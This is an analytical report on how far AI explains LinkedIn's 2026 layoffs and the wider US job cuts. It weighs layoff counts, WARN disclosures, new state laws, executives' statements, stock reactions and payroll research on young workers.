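Roughly two-thirds of the Californians who lost their jobs in May worked in software development. How strongly that points to AI depends on how many developers LinkedIn had to begin with:

- If developers made up two-thirds of LinkedIn's Californian staff, they were no more likely than anyone else to lose their jobs.
- If they made up 60%, they were about 30% more likely.
- If they made up 40%, they were about three times as likely.

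LinkedIn has not published the share, but it is probably high because Mountain View is the company's headquarters and lost the most jobs. Business Today (2026) reported that the 66 affected remote workers were also connected to that office, which brings its total to 418 of the 606.

Comparing the 2026 cuts with those a year earlier gives slight support to the idea that coding tools had become good enough to shrink engineering teams. In May 2025, Verdict reported, 71 of the 159 jobs LinkedIn cut in Mountain View, or about 45%, were in software engineering. The share rose to two-thirds in 2026. But the 2026 figure covers all of California and includes managers, while the 2025 figure covers a single office and leaves out jobs such as machine learning specialist, which many people would count as software work. Counting both years the same way might remove most of the difference.

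The 2025 layoffs also included specialists in systems infrastructure and DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Dismissing people who know how to run infrastructure seems an unlikely first step for a company planning to invest in it, though LinkedIn may have changed its priorities over the following year.

AI could have removed engineering jobs at LinkedIn without writing any code, by reducing the number of systems engineers had to maintain. According to VentureBeat, one large language model replaced five separate retrieval systems in the new feed. Engineers had to maintain and tune each of the five, and a single system may need fewer engineers. By the definitions used here, this would be replacement, at least in part, because the model would be doing work that engineers used to do by adjusting five sets of rules. Nobody has reported that the teams behind the old systems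 lost their jobs, and LinkedIn could have moved them to other projects.

The evidence from outside engineering is mixed. In Australia, where LinkedIn has about 350 staff, Mediaweek reported that the 2025 cuts fell mainly on editorial teams but that the 2026 cuts were understood to have spared them. Writing and editing are among the tasks that AI can speed up most. If LinkedIn had been cutting the jobs most exposed to AI first, the remaining editors would have been likely targets in 2026, though there may have been few left to cut.

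The only direct evidence that AI affected how LinkedIn organised its staff comes from marketing. index.vn's unsigned summary of Jensen's memo adds a third reason to competition and infrastructure costs, which is that AI was changing how people work. According to the summary, she merged marketing groups that did similar things and told staff to adopt AI tools that would "extend human creativity and judgment". The summary is a weak source because it is unsigned, but Mediaweek also gave AI, alongside costs, as a reason for the restructuring.

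If the summary is accurate, Jensen was describing a reorganisation around AI, which Reuters' source did not rule out. But merging groups that duplicate each other's work reduces the number of people needed whether or not anyone uses AI, and Jensen's reasons may not apply to other departments. Only about 200 of the 606 people in California worked outside software development, spread across marketing, sales, product and other functions.

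Shapero expected AI to save a lot of labour. In June 2025, when he was chief operating officer, he told Fortune (2025) that tasks making up half of a recruiter's week could be automated. He said LinkedIn was hiring people for "AI fluency and agency", meaning the ability to use the tools and the initiative to look for new solutions. A chief executive with those views is more likely than most to think his own teams are too big. But his remarks are weak evidence that he cut 875 jobs because of AI, particularly as he was talking about his customers' recruiters, who would spend the time they saved with candidates.

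His estimate also suggests a risk to LinkedIn that none of the main explanations covers. Companies pay LinkedIn for tools that their recruiters use. If AI does free half of a recruiter's week, some customers will employ fewer recruiters and may buy fewer subscriptions. LinkedIn would then have a reason to cut costs before its sales fell. Reuters noted a general fear that AI would disrupt established software companies. Jensen's remark about competition would also fit this explanation, but LinkedIn's accelerating revenue does not yet fit it.

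### How far the evidence separates the explanations

Pandemic overhiring is probably not the main cause of the layoffs, because LinkedIn had already cut jobs repeatedly and was earning more than twice as much revenue per employee as in 2020. Outright replacement by AI is also unlikely to account for more than a small part of them. One of Reuters' sources denied it, Shapero was cutting things that AI can't do, and nobody has identified a team whose work AI took over. That source was anonymous and may have had reasons to protect the company, so the other two points should carry more weight.

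The best-supported explanation is the one Shapero put first, that LinkedIn wanted to be more profitable. The cuts to events, vendors and offices fit it, as do the flat hardware budget, the timing and the healthy revenue. But this explanation is incomplete, because LinkedIn presumably wanted higher profit in 2024 as well, when the press reported no large layoffs there. Something probably made managers try harder in 2025 and 2026.

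Rising AI costs are a good candidate. LinkedIn may have been spending more on its own servers, as Jensen described, or Microsoft may have wanted to protect its margin across the group. IBTimes UK, citing Fast Company, said LinkedIn's layoffs made room for Microsoft's AI spending. That is plausible, but the evidence is only that the layoffs and the spending happened together. TechRadar points out that Microsoft is building overwhelmingly for Azure customers, and that LinkedIn's computing is tiny in comparison.

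Reorganisation around AI probably contributed to the marketing cuts and may have contributed more to the engineering cuts. It is hard to separate from the search for profit, because managers who need to save 5% will look for teams that can get by with fewer people, and AI tools make such teams easier to find. Anticipatory layoffs are even harder to identify, because the same job titles would appear in the same WARN notices. The difference would be in what managers expected AI to do by 2027.

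As a rough calculation, suppose LinkedIn would have repeated its 2025 layoffs anyway, as part of regular planning. That would account for 281 of the 606 jobs lost in California and leave 325, slightly more than half, for whatever was new in 2026. AI could have caused all of those 325 cuts or none of them. It could also have caused some of the first 281, because LinkedIn was already using AI in 2025. The public evidence is consistent with AI causing almost any share of the cuts if its effect on costs counts, but not with AI replacing a large share of the workers.

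LinkedIn could settle most of this with records it almost certainly has:

- Budgets for the fiscal year that began in July 2026, in the versions from before and after the layoffs. If money left payroll and reappeared under servers or AI services, these were funding layoffs. If it reappeared as profit, they were mainly about the margin.
- The dates on which managers set a savings target and chose the jobs to cut. A target that came first would suggest that AI, at most, influenced which people had to leave.
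- A list of what each dismissed person did and who or what does it now. Tasks that software has taken over are evidence of replacement, and tasks that colleagues now do with AI tools are evidence of reorganisation. If nobody does them any more, LinkedIn simply dropped the work.
- Figures for the output of engineering teams before and after they adopted AI tools, together with any forecasts that managers relied on. Jobs that went on the strength of a forecast alone were anticipatory layoffs.
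- Job openings since May. If LinkedIn has been filling similar posts again, it either cut too deeply or wanted different people.
- Any headcount or margin target that Microsoft gave LinkedIn in the months before Shapero took over, since he may have inherited the decision along with the job.

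## Whether companies' stated reasons can be trusted

LinkedIn has not published the records that would show why it cut jobs, and other companies rarely publish such records. Most figures for layoffs caused by AI therefore depend on what employers choose to say.

### How the counts work

The figure journalists quote most comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals for the first eleven months of the year, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives the number that employers attributed to AI.

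| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |

AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled, but the number of cuts attributed to it rose by 160%. The share rose faster because other layoffs fell. Government job cuts dropped by 92%, from nearly 300,000 to 23,794, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the total. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 12%.

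The number of cuts employers attribute to AI varies too much from month to month to be explained by improvements in AI alone. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. That puts AI's share of cuts at about 3% in October and 28% in November.

A few large announcements can produce a jump like this. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and CFi.CN reports that the company plans to do so through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their most since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Blumenfeld does not say how many cuts were Procter & Gamble's, but they probably make up a large part of both totals and may make up much of the AI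 total too.

If so, many of the people counted in November's AI figure still have their jobs and may keep them for years. Challenger counts announcements, which can include cuts that a company announces in 2026 but plans to finish in 2030. But Giella wrote that employers "shed" more than 75,000 jobs in November, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) used the same word.

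Companies in more industries are also now citing AI. Technology accounted for about 51,000 of the roughly 55,000 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025, according to AllMind AI's *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*. In November 2026 Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that makers of consumer products and insurers were now citing it as well. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest monthly total on record. The spread beyond technology weakens the view that "AI layoffs" are mostly technology companies correcting their pandemic hiring, since makers of consumer products have no obvious surplus of programmers from 2021. But plans that run to 2030 must rest partly on forecasts, so some of these cuts are based on what companies expect AI to do.

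A bigger weakness is that sorting cuts by stated reason doesn't show whether the reason is true. The AI total can include companies that falsely blame AI and miss companies that don't disclose its role. Companies that give two causes, as Coinbase did, also don't fit neatly into a single category.

These errors can combine. Suppose 100 companies each cut 100 jobs, and AI is the main cause at 20 of them.

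- Half of those 20 admit it, and the other ten give a safer reason.
- Of the 80 companies with other causes, one in ten blames AI anyway, which makes eight.
- The count therefore attributes 18% of the cuts to AI. This is close to the true 20%, although eight of the 18 companies in the AI column don't belong there and ten that do are missing.

Suppose the causes stay the same the next year but blaming AI becomes more respectable. Sixteen of the 20 now admit that AI was the cause, and 16 of the 80 use it as an excuse. The share attributed to AI rises from 18% to 32%, even though AI replaced no more workers than before. Part of the real increase from 4.7% to 20.6% could have happened this way, and Challenger's figures can't show how much.

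Other trackers use different rules and get different totals. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025, updated since) draws on company disclosures, earnings calls and press reports that name AI or automation as a driver. Its 2026 total had passed 170,000 affected employees by 2 October, while Challenger's AI total was only about 121,000 at the end of that month.

Layoffs.fyi counts layoffs at technology companies, including those outside the United States, and doesn't sort them by cause. The site is useful for following the industry, but a journalist who quotes its total in a story about AI replacing workers is including layoffs made for other reasons, such as falling sales. Layoffs.fyi counted about 124,000 layoffs in all of 2025, while Challenger recorded 153,536 technology cuts in the first eleven months alone.

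### What employers tell New York

Since March 2025, New York State has required employers filing a WARN notice to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

By February 2026 New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reported that none had named AI. The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked publicly about adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). National Law Review still reported in May that no notices had named AI. Giella also gave the figure as zero on 3 December, though she was describing "the year since" the change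 and may have been repeating the spring figure.

The likelihood that none of the 162 New York employers would tick the box depends on how many had a reason to. Nationally, employers attributed about 4.5% of announced job cuts to AI in 2025. If each New York employer had an independent 4.5% chance of ticking the box, the chance that none would tick it would be about 1 in 1,700 (0.955^162). But 4.5% is a share of jobs, not employers, and most of the cuts came from technology companies concentrated in California and Washington State. If only 1% of New York's employers had a reason to tick the box, the chance that none would tick it would be about 1 in 5.

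The result up to February is therefore less damning than it looks, and it gives some support to Hoffman's statement that month that AI was causing almost none of the layoffs. If the result really did stay at zero until December, that would be much harder to explain, because by then employers nationwide were attributing a fifth of their cuts to AI.

An employer might leave the box empty even if AI mattered. National Law Review points out that the state never amended the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation and whether AI has to be the only cause. The form's word "contributed" suggests that a partial cause is enough, but a cautious lawyer could still advise a client to leave the box empty. In a funding layoff, the employer could honestly leave it empty.

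Admitting that AI caused layoffs might also have cost employers money. When Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the change in January 2025, her plan was to require employers to give workers affected by AI-related mass layoffs access to training, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned at the time that employers might be reluctant to admit that AI was the reason.

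The form misses small layoffs, because New York employers with at least 50 full-time staff only have to file it when they plan to lay off 25 or more people. In July 2026, a nurses' union said that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). If the union is right, AI replaced these nurses, but the layoff was too small to require a notice. The form also misses companies that stop hiring.

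### Laws that would require an answer

California has gone further than New York. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law leaves the existing size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). According to an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, prepared for the California State Assembly, policymakers lacked reliable data on AI's part in layoffs and hiring freezes.

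The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish a quarterly summary of the disclosures. LinkedIn filed both its May notices and its latest ones long before that, although the layoffs announced in the latest notices reportedly take effect on 12 July 2027.

Connecticut's governor signed a law in June 2026 that covers AI in WARN notices, and it came into force in October. Several other proposals were still waiting for a vote or a signature when officials or journalists last reported on them:

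- New York's legislature has passed S8706-B, the AI Labor Information Act. It would apply to any publicly traded company doing business in the state and to other businesses with more than 50 employees. They would have to estimate each year how many people they had displaced or hired, and how many posts they had left empty, "due in full or in part" to AI. The first reports would be due on 1 March 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026). On 27 August its sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it, in New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).
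- New York State Senate's *AN ACT to amend the labor law* (2026) would write the AI question into the state's WARN law, which might settle whether employers have to answer it.
- New York's proposed automation displacement protection act would make employers describe the tasks they were automating and identify the supplier of the AI. Affected staff would get 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place in a retraining programme. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day.
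- In the US Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a version followed in the House in June 2026.

S8706-B is probably the most useful of these for measuring AI's effect, because it covers posts that companies chose not to fill, which layoff counts miss. But its penalties are weak. Thompson Coburn describes a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to file, or $182,500 over a full year, which is negligible for a company of Amazon's size. The fine is for a missing report, so a company could avoid it by filing an implausibly low estimate on time.

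The wording of each law will also affect what employers report. An employer required to report layoffs "caused by" AI can leave out a team that shrank because of both AI and falling sales, while one required to report jobs lost "in part" because of AI should include it. The same layoffs could truthfully be reported as a small number in California and a large one in New York.

Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". More detailed questions would help. An employer can tick a box or leave it empty without much thought, but if it has to list the tasks it automated, dismissed workers can dispute the list.

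### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Hoffman argues that AI lets a company present layoffs as a sign of strength. This explains only why a company might exaggerate AI's role. Companies that sell AI tools, as Block now does, have another reason to exaggerate it. Blaming AI also spares managers from saying that they hired badly.

Companies have equally obvious reasons to keep quiet about AI's role in layoffs. An admission angers staff and customers, gives unions something to use against the company, and adds paperwork under laws like those in New York and California.

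In early 2024, UPS gave conflicting accounts of AI's role in its layoffs within days. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's 116-year history. For example, she said, salespeople could now write proposals without asking pricing experts for help. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers at UPS and that executives had not explicitly connected it to the layoffs. Fortune (2024) called this "an AI two-step," in which companies show investors how much AI can save while avoiding any direct link to job losses.

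More recent announcements have the same ambiguity. HubSpot, a software company, laid off about 660 people. Its chief executive, Yamini Rangan, wrote that the cuts were "not driven by AI-related efficiencies", but also that the company's AI-focused strategy meant it had to move faster. Managers at monday.com, another software company, cut about 620 jobs and said they did not intend the layoffs as a direct replacement of staff. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* still lists both companies. Their denials may be too narrow, since they would hold even if the companies had cut jobs to reorganise around AI, but the article's title goes further than either company's statement.

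Employers seem most likely to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to investors and customers, and to understate it on government forms and in answers to reporters. So 142,393 announced cuts and zero ticked boxes can both be poor measures of that role. The two numbers also cover different places and partly different periods, so they don't strictly contradict each other, and averaging them would be meaningless.

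A statement deserves more trust when it doesn't benefit the person making it. Dorsey gained nothing by conceding that Block had overhired, and Zuckerberg embarrassed himself when he told staff that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Specific claims also deserve more trust than vague ones. Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast think a plan must name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Few of the spring's announcements named that work. Block's November notice came closer, though it didn't use the word AI.

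### Amazon's changing explanations

Amazon has said different things about AI and its corporate jobs. On 17 June 2025, CEO Andy Jassy wrote to staff that he expected the corporate workforce to shrink over the next few years as AI made the company more efficient. The Wall Street Journal reported this as a prediction that AI would lead to job cuts, and the New York City Comptroller (2025) later cited that story in a paper on AI. The cuts began four months after Jassy's message.

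| Date | Event | What Amazon said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | Jassy's memo | AI would reduce the corporate workforce in the next few years |
| 28 October 2025 | 14,000 job cuts | AI was transforming business, and Amazon needed fewer layers |
| 30 October 2025 | Jassy's call with investors | the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" |
| January 2026 | 16,000 job cuts | no explicit link between AI and the cuts |
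| By February 2026 | New York WARN notices | Amazon did not tick the box for automation |

On the October call, Jassy also denied that the cuts were mainly financial. He attributed them to culture, by which he meant that Amazon had too many layers of management.

These statements can all be true, because in June Jassy was predicting the next few years and in October he was describing one round of layoffs. His "not right now" did not rule out AI causing later ones. On this reading, Amazon removed surplus managers first, and the reductions Jassy expected from AI are mostly still to come.

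His expectations may also have made the October cuts easier. A manager who thinks a department will need fewer people in two years has less reason to protect its weakest posts today. The layoffs would then have been made partly in anticipation of AI, and Jassy could still say that AI hadn't driven them, because no working AI system had replaced anyone.

Jassy's audience had also changed. In his June memo, he urged employees to learn to use AI, and a warning about future jobs gave them a reason to. By October thousands of people were losing their jobs, and blaming software would have caused more anger. Amazon also had a strong commercial reason to credit AI, because it sells AI services to other companies, yet Jassy told investors that AI wasn't the cause. His denial, like LinkedIn's silence in May, doesn't fit the tendency Hoffman described.

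Job titles would help show whether Amazon was mainly removing layers of management. If it was, managers should make up a much larger share of the people it dismissed than of its corporate staff. If most of the 30,000 were engineers, writers and analysts who managed nobody, removing layers would explain little of the reduction.

### Whether investors reward companies for naming AI

Hoffman's claim that AI makes a layoff look strong is partly about investors, so share prices should be relevant. Block, the best-known case, seems to support him. Its shares rose more than 20% in after-hours trading on 26 February, when Dorsey announced the layoffs. Shares in Snap and Cisco also rose after the companies announced job cuts.

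However, Block published strong quarterly results and a high target for 2026 in the same letter as the layoffs. Investors were reacting to the results, the target, the expected payroll savings and the talk of AI all at once, so the share price alone doesn't show how much each one mattered. A company that cuts 40% of its wage bill might see its shares jump even if it gives a reason unrelated to AI.

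In the Financial Times analysis of July 2026, most job-cut announcements did not lift the company's share price the next day. Over 30 trading days, or about six weeks, companies that cited AI trailed the technology-heavy Nasdaq index by almost 10%.

An analyst makes this comparison by subtracting the index's return over the 30 days from each company's return over the same days. The average of the differences shows how the group did relative to the market. The companies below are invented.

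| Company | First day | After 30 days | Nasdaq over the same 30 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +15% | +2% | +6% | −4 points |
| B | +3% | −12% | +4% | −16 points |
| C | −2% | −5% | +5% | −10 points |
| D | −4% | −6% | +3% | −9 points |
| Average | +3% | −5.25% | +4.5% | −9.75 points |

Company A would get the headlines because a 15% jump is more newsworthy than a 2% fall. Someone who remembered only A would conclude that investors welcome AI layoffs. But even A's shareholders would have done better owning the index, because most of the first day's gain was gone after six weeks.

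Thirty days is still a short and noisy period. If a share typically moves by 2.5% a day, its 30-day return will often differ from expectations by about 14 percentage points (2.5 multiplied by the square root of 30), so a 10% shortfall at one company means very little. If the shares of 25 companies moved independently, the typical error in their average return would be about 3 points, and a 10% shortfall would be hard to attribute to chance. But technology shares tend to fall together, and many companies announced layoffs in the same few weeks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

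The choice of index matters too. A few very large companies account for much of the Nasdaq, so if makers of AI chips have a good month, a payments company or a small software firm will trail the index whatever it says about layoffs. Investors were also worried in 2026 that AI would take customers away from established software companies. This gave those companies a particular reason to talk about AI when they cut jobs, and their shares might have fallen anyway.

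A count by the broadcaster CNBC has more serious problems. According to Briefs, CNBC tracked 23 S&P 500 companies that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI, and on 15 May 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price, by about 25% on average. That average leaves out the ten that had not fallen. If those ten had gained 30% on average, the whole group would have been down by only about 1%.

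The count also mixes very different periods. Shares of Salesforce, which credited AI agents with replacing some support engineers, had fallen about 32% since September 2025. Nike's had fallen about 35% since January, after it cut nearly 800 distribution jobs and cited automation. Few investors would have sold Nike shares because of those cuts, and the price could have fallen for many other reasons.

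The Financial Times result is better evidence, and it counts against the idea that blaming AI reliably impresses investors for more than a day or so. It doesn't show that blaming AI hurts a company's share price. To show that, an analyst would need to compare each company with a similar one that cut the same share of its staff in the same month but gave another reason. If, for example, the companies that blamed AI trailed the index by 10% and those that blamed weak sales trailed it by 15%, AI would have been the better excuse, as Hoffman suggested.

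Managers may have noticed the poor share returns, since employers attributed far fewer cuts to AI from August to October, the three months after the Financial Times published its finding. But employers could equally have had fewer such cuts to announce, and the rise in November came largely from industries that had seldom mentioned AI before. LinkedIn's layoffs can't show which explanation is right, because the company has no shares of its own and 875 jobs are far too few to move Microsoft's share price.

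## What employment data show about AI and job losses

Payroll records show who had a job, in what occupation and at what age. They don't include the reason for a job cut, so an employer can't use them to blame AI or to hide its role. The best-known American study of such records found no widespread loss of jobs to AI up to June 2026, but found that people aged 22 to 25 were falling steadily further behind in the occupations where AI can do the most.

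### How researchers look for an effect

Several research teams have combined estimates of AI exposure with employment records, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. The method usually works like this:

1. Researchers score each occupation's AI exposure. One common score starts from a list of the tasks in each occupation and estimates how many of them a large language model could do or speed up. Another counts how often people ask a chatbot for help with those tasks.
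2. They sort the occupations into groups, often five, from least to most exposed. Bookkeeping clerks and receptionists score fairly high, and construction workers score low.
3. They follow employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and check whether the exposed groups fall behind.

This comparison removes anything that affects all jobs equally. If a recession destroys 5% of the jobs in every group, the gap between the groups stays the same. But the comparison can mislead if something other than AI hits exposed occupations harder. These occupations are mostly office jobs, and they often require a degree. Economists therefore worry about several other causes:

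- US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Expensive borrowing discourages companies from expanding.
- Office and technology jobs did unusually well during the pandemic, so a later fall might only be a return to normal.
- Tariffs raise costs and make it harder for employers to plan.
- Offshoring moves work to cheaper countries. A job that someone does entirely on a screen is often easy to move abroad and also easy for AI to help with.

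Researchers can reduce some of these problems by comparing workers inside the same firm in the same month. If a bank stops hiring both tellers and security guards because its profits have fallen, the gap between the two occupations doesn't change. They can also compare young workers with older ones in the same occupation, since high interest rates that hurt accountancy firms should put 45-year-old accountants at risk as well as younger ones.

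The comparison by age has a weakness. Young people depend more on new hiring than people who already have jobs, so any general hiring freeze will hurt them more, whether or not AI caused it.

### The 19% gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees.

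Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%, which is slightly slower growth rather than mass unemployment.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed jobs. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each set of occupations in November 2022, there were about 89 in the exposed set by June 2026 and 110 in the less exposed set. The gap is the amount by which the exposed set fell short of keeping pace:

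1 − 89/110 = 19%

More than half of the 19% gap comes from a fall in the number of young workers in exposed jobs, and the rest from growth in less exposed jobs, so the figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. The fall and the growth can also be connected. If a graduate who can't find work as a programmer takes a warehouse job, the exposed group has one fewer worker and the less exposed group has one more, so one person's change of plans adds to both parts of the gap.

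Total employment could also stay healthy despite this gap. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, the lost jobs would equal at most about 1.2% of the sample's employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21), spread over more than three years. A loss of that size could be hardly noticeable in national totals even if it were serious for new graduates.

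Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Workers aged 26 to 30 did somewhat worse in exposed occupations, but the difference was less than half that for the youngest group. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%.

The study's published figures make the trend look steeper than it was because they use different measures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 13% relative decline in its first version, in August 2025, and 16% in its November version. Both figures came from a within-firm comparison, while the 19% figure is a simpler measure that doesn't account for which firm people work for. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months, rather than the six points between 13% and 19%.

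The change of measure also weakened the study somewhat, because the within-firm comparison had done more to keep troubles at particular companies from distorting the results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that after they improved how they matched workers to occupations, the within-firm results still pointed in the same direction but depended more on technical choices. They describe their findings as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

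### Fewer hires without more layoffs

A company can shrink a group of workers without dismissing anyone. For example, an insurer might have 100 junior analysts. Each year 25 of them resign or are promoted, and the insurer hires 25 replacements. If it then buys an AI system that handles routine analysis and hires only 20 replacements a year, it will have 80 junior analysts after four years. It will have cut 20 junior jobs without announcing layoffs, filing a WARN notice or giving anyone a reason.

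Brynjolfsson and colleagues found something similar in the payroll records. Hiring rates for young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations diverged after 2022. Separation rates, which measure how many people leave their employers, fell in both groups, and they fell at least as much for young workers in highly exposed jobs as for those in the least exposed jobs. If companies had been replacing young workers on a large scale, separations should have risen most where exposure was highest.

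Separations can fall even when layoffs rise, because they normally include resignations as well as dismissals, and people resign less when other jobs are hard to find. Suppose 20 of 100 workers resign in a good year and two are laid off, while in a bad year 12 resign and five are laid off. Separations fall from 22 to 17 although layoffs more than double. A fall in separations therefore makes mass displacement unlikely but doesn't rule out some increase in AI layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hyman and others, which found suggestive evidence that AI-exposed graduates were laid off at higher rates in California, where most of LinkedIn's known cuts took place.

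Hoffman can be right that many companies misleadingly blame AI for their layoffs even if AI is also making it harder for young people to get their first job, because layoffs and hiring are separate. A count of announced job cuts would not include the insurer, even if every employer were honest about its reasons.

But Hoffman also said that the shortage of entry-level jobs was "not really because of AI". The payroll records are stronger evidence against this claim, which is about hiring, than against his claims about layoffs. If even a third of the 19% gap is due to AI, he was too dismissive of its effect.

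Weak hiring can have causes other than AI, though, as Canada's youth job market suggests. Royer and Tapp (2026) calculated in *The Weakest Link* that weak hiring accounted for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment there. But the weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers more often work in shops and restaurants than in software or accounting, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

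### Could something else explain the gap?

The researchers tested several rival explanations by adding measures of them to the comparison. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. The two columns use different sets of firms.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
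|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap between occupations with more and less AI exposure. Construction and similar occupations are sensitive to borrowing costs but have little AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed group. The gap also kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. However, the interest-rate measure is based on episodes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work.

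The pandemic boom explains the earlier part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the boom, which was undone by about November 2022. The remaining 17 took young workers in exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic position, and pandemic overhiring is a poor explanation for that part.

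Tariffs came too late to start the divergence. The gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, only a few months after the large US tariff increases of that spring. Tariffs could have widened the gap since then, and the study does not adjust for them.

Offshoring is harder to exclude. The best evidence against it comes from jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young workers also lost ground in the ones more exposed to AI. Offshoring could still explain part of the loss among programmers and customer service staff.

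Researchers directly disagree about the role of remote work. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. They found that the effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappears once remote work is taken into account, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Remote work may reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train when they are not in the office.

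Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Lambert and Schindler used job adverts and online professional profiles, with a seniority rating for each role, while Brynjolfsson's team used ADP payroll records and workers' ages. A 40-year-old who changes career could therefore count as junior by role but not by age. Payroll records are better evidence of who has a job, but neither method can fully separate the effects of two factors that affect many of the same occupations.

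Differences in education between occupations are the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate by half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. With all three adjustments, the estimate for firms in the data since 2018 is −8 points, with a margin of error from about −19 to +3, which includes both the full effect and no effect.

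It isn't clear that researchers should adjust for education. If pandemic school closures left graduates less prepared, or the market for graduates weakened for some other reason, ignoring education would exaggerate AI's effect. But AI may be especially good at textbook knowledge. In that case, graduates' jobs are falling behind because of AI, and adjusting for education removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates, so researchers have few jobs with similar shares of graduates to compare.

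The strongest evidence that AI is contributing to job losses comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts requests to its chatbot Claude into those that hand over a task and those that help a person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) increase in the share of an occupation's requests that handed over a task. The figure was under 4% for ages 26 to 30 and under 1% for workers over 40. In occupations where people mostly used AI as a helper, young workers' employment showed no such decline, and workers in their forties did slightly better.

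Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. The pattern is still a correlation, and the evidence for it comes from the customers of one AI company.

### Does the gap exist outside ADP's records?

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and workers in AI-exposed occupations compared with the American economy, and its main version includes only firms that survived for the whole period. Job titles were missing for about 30% of workers, though filling them in changed the results little.

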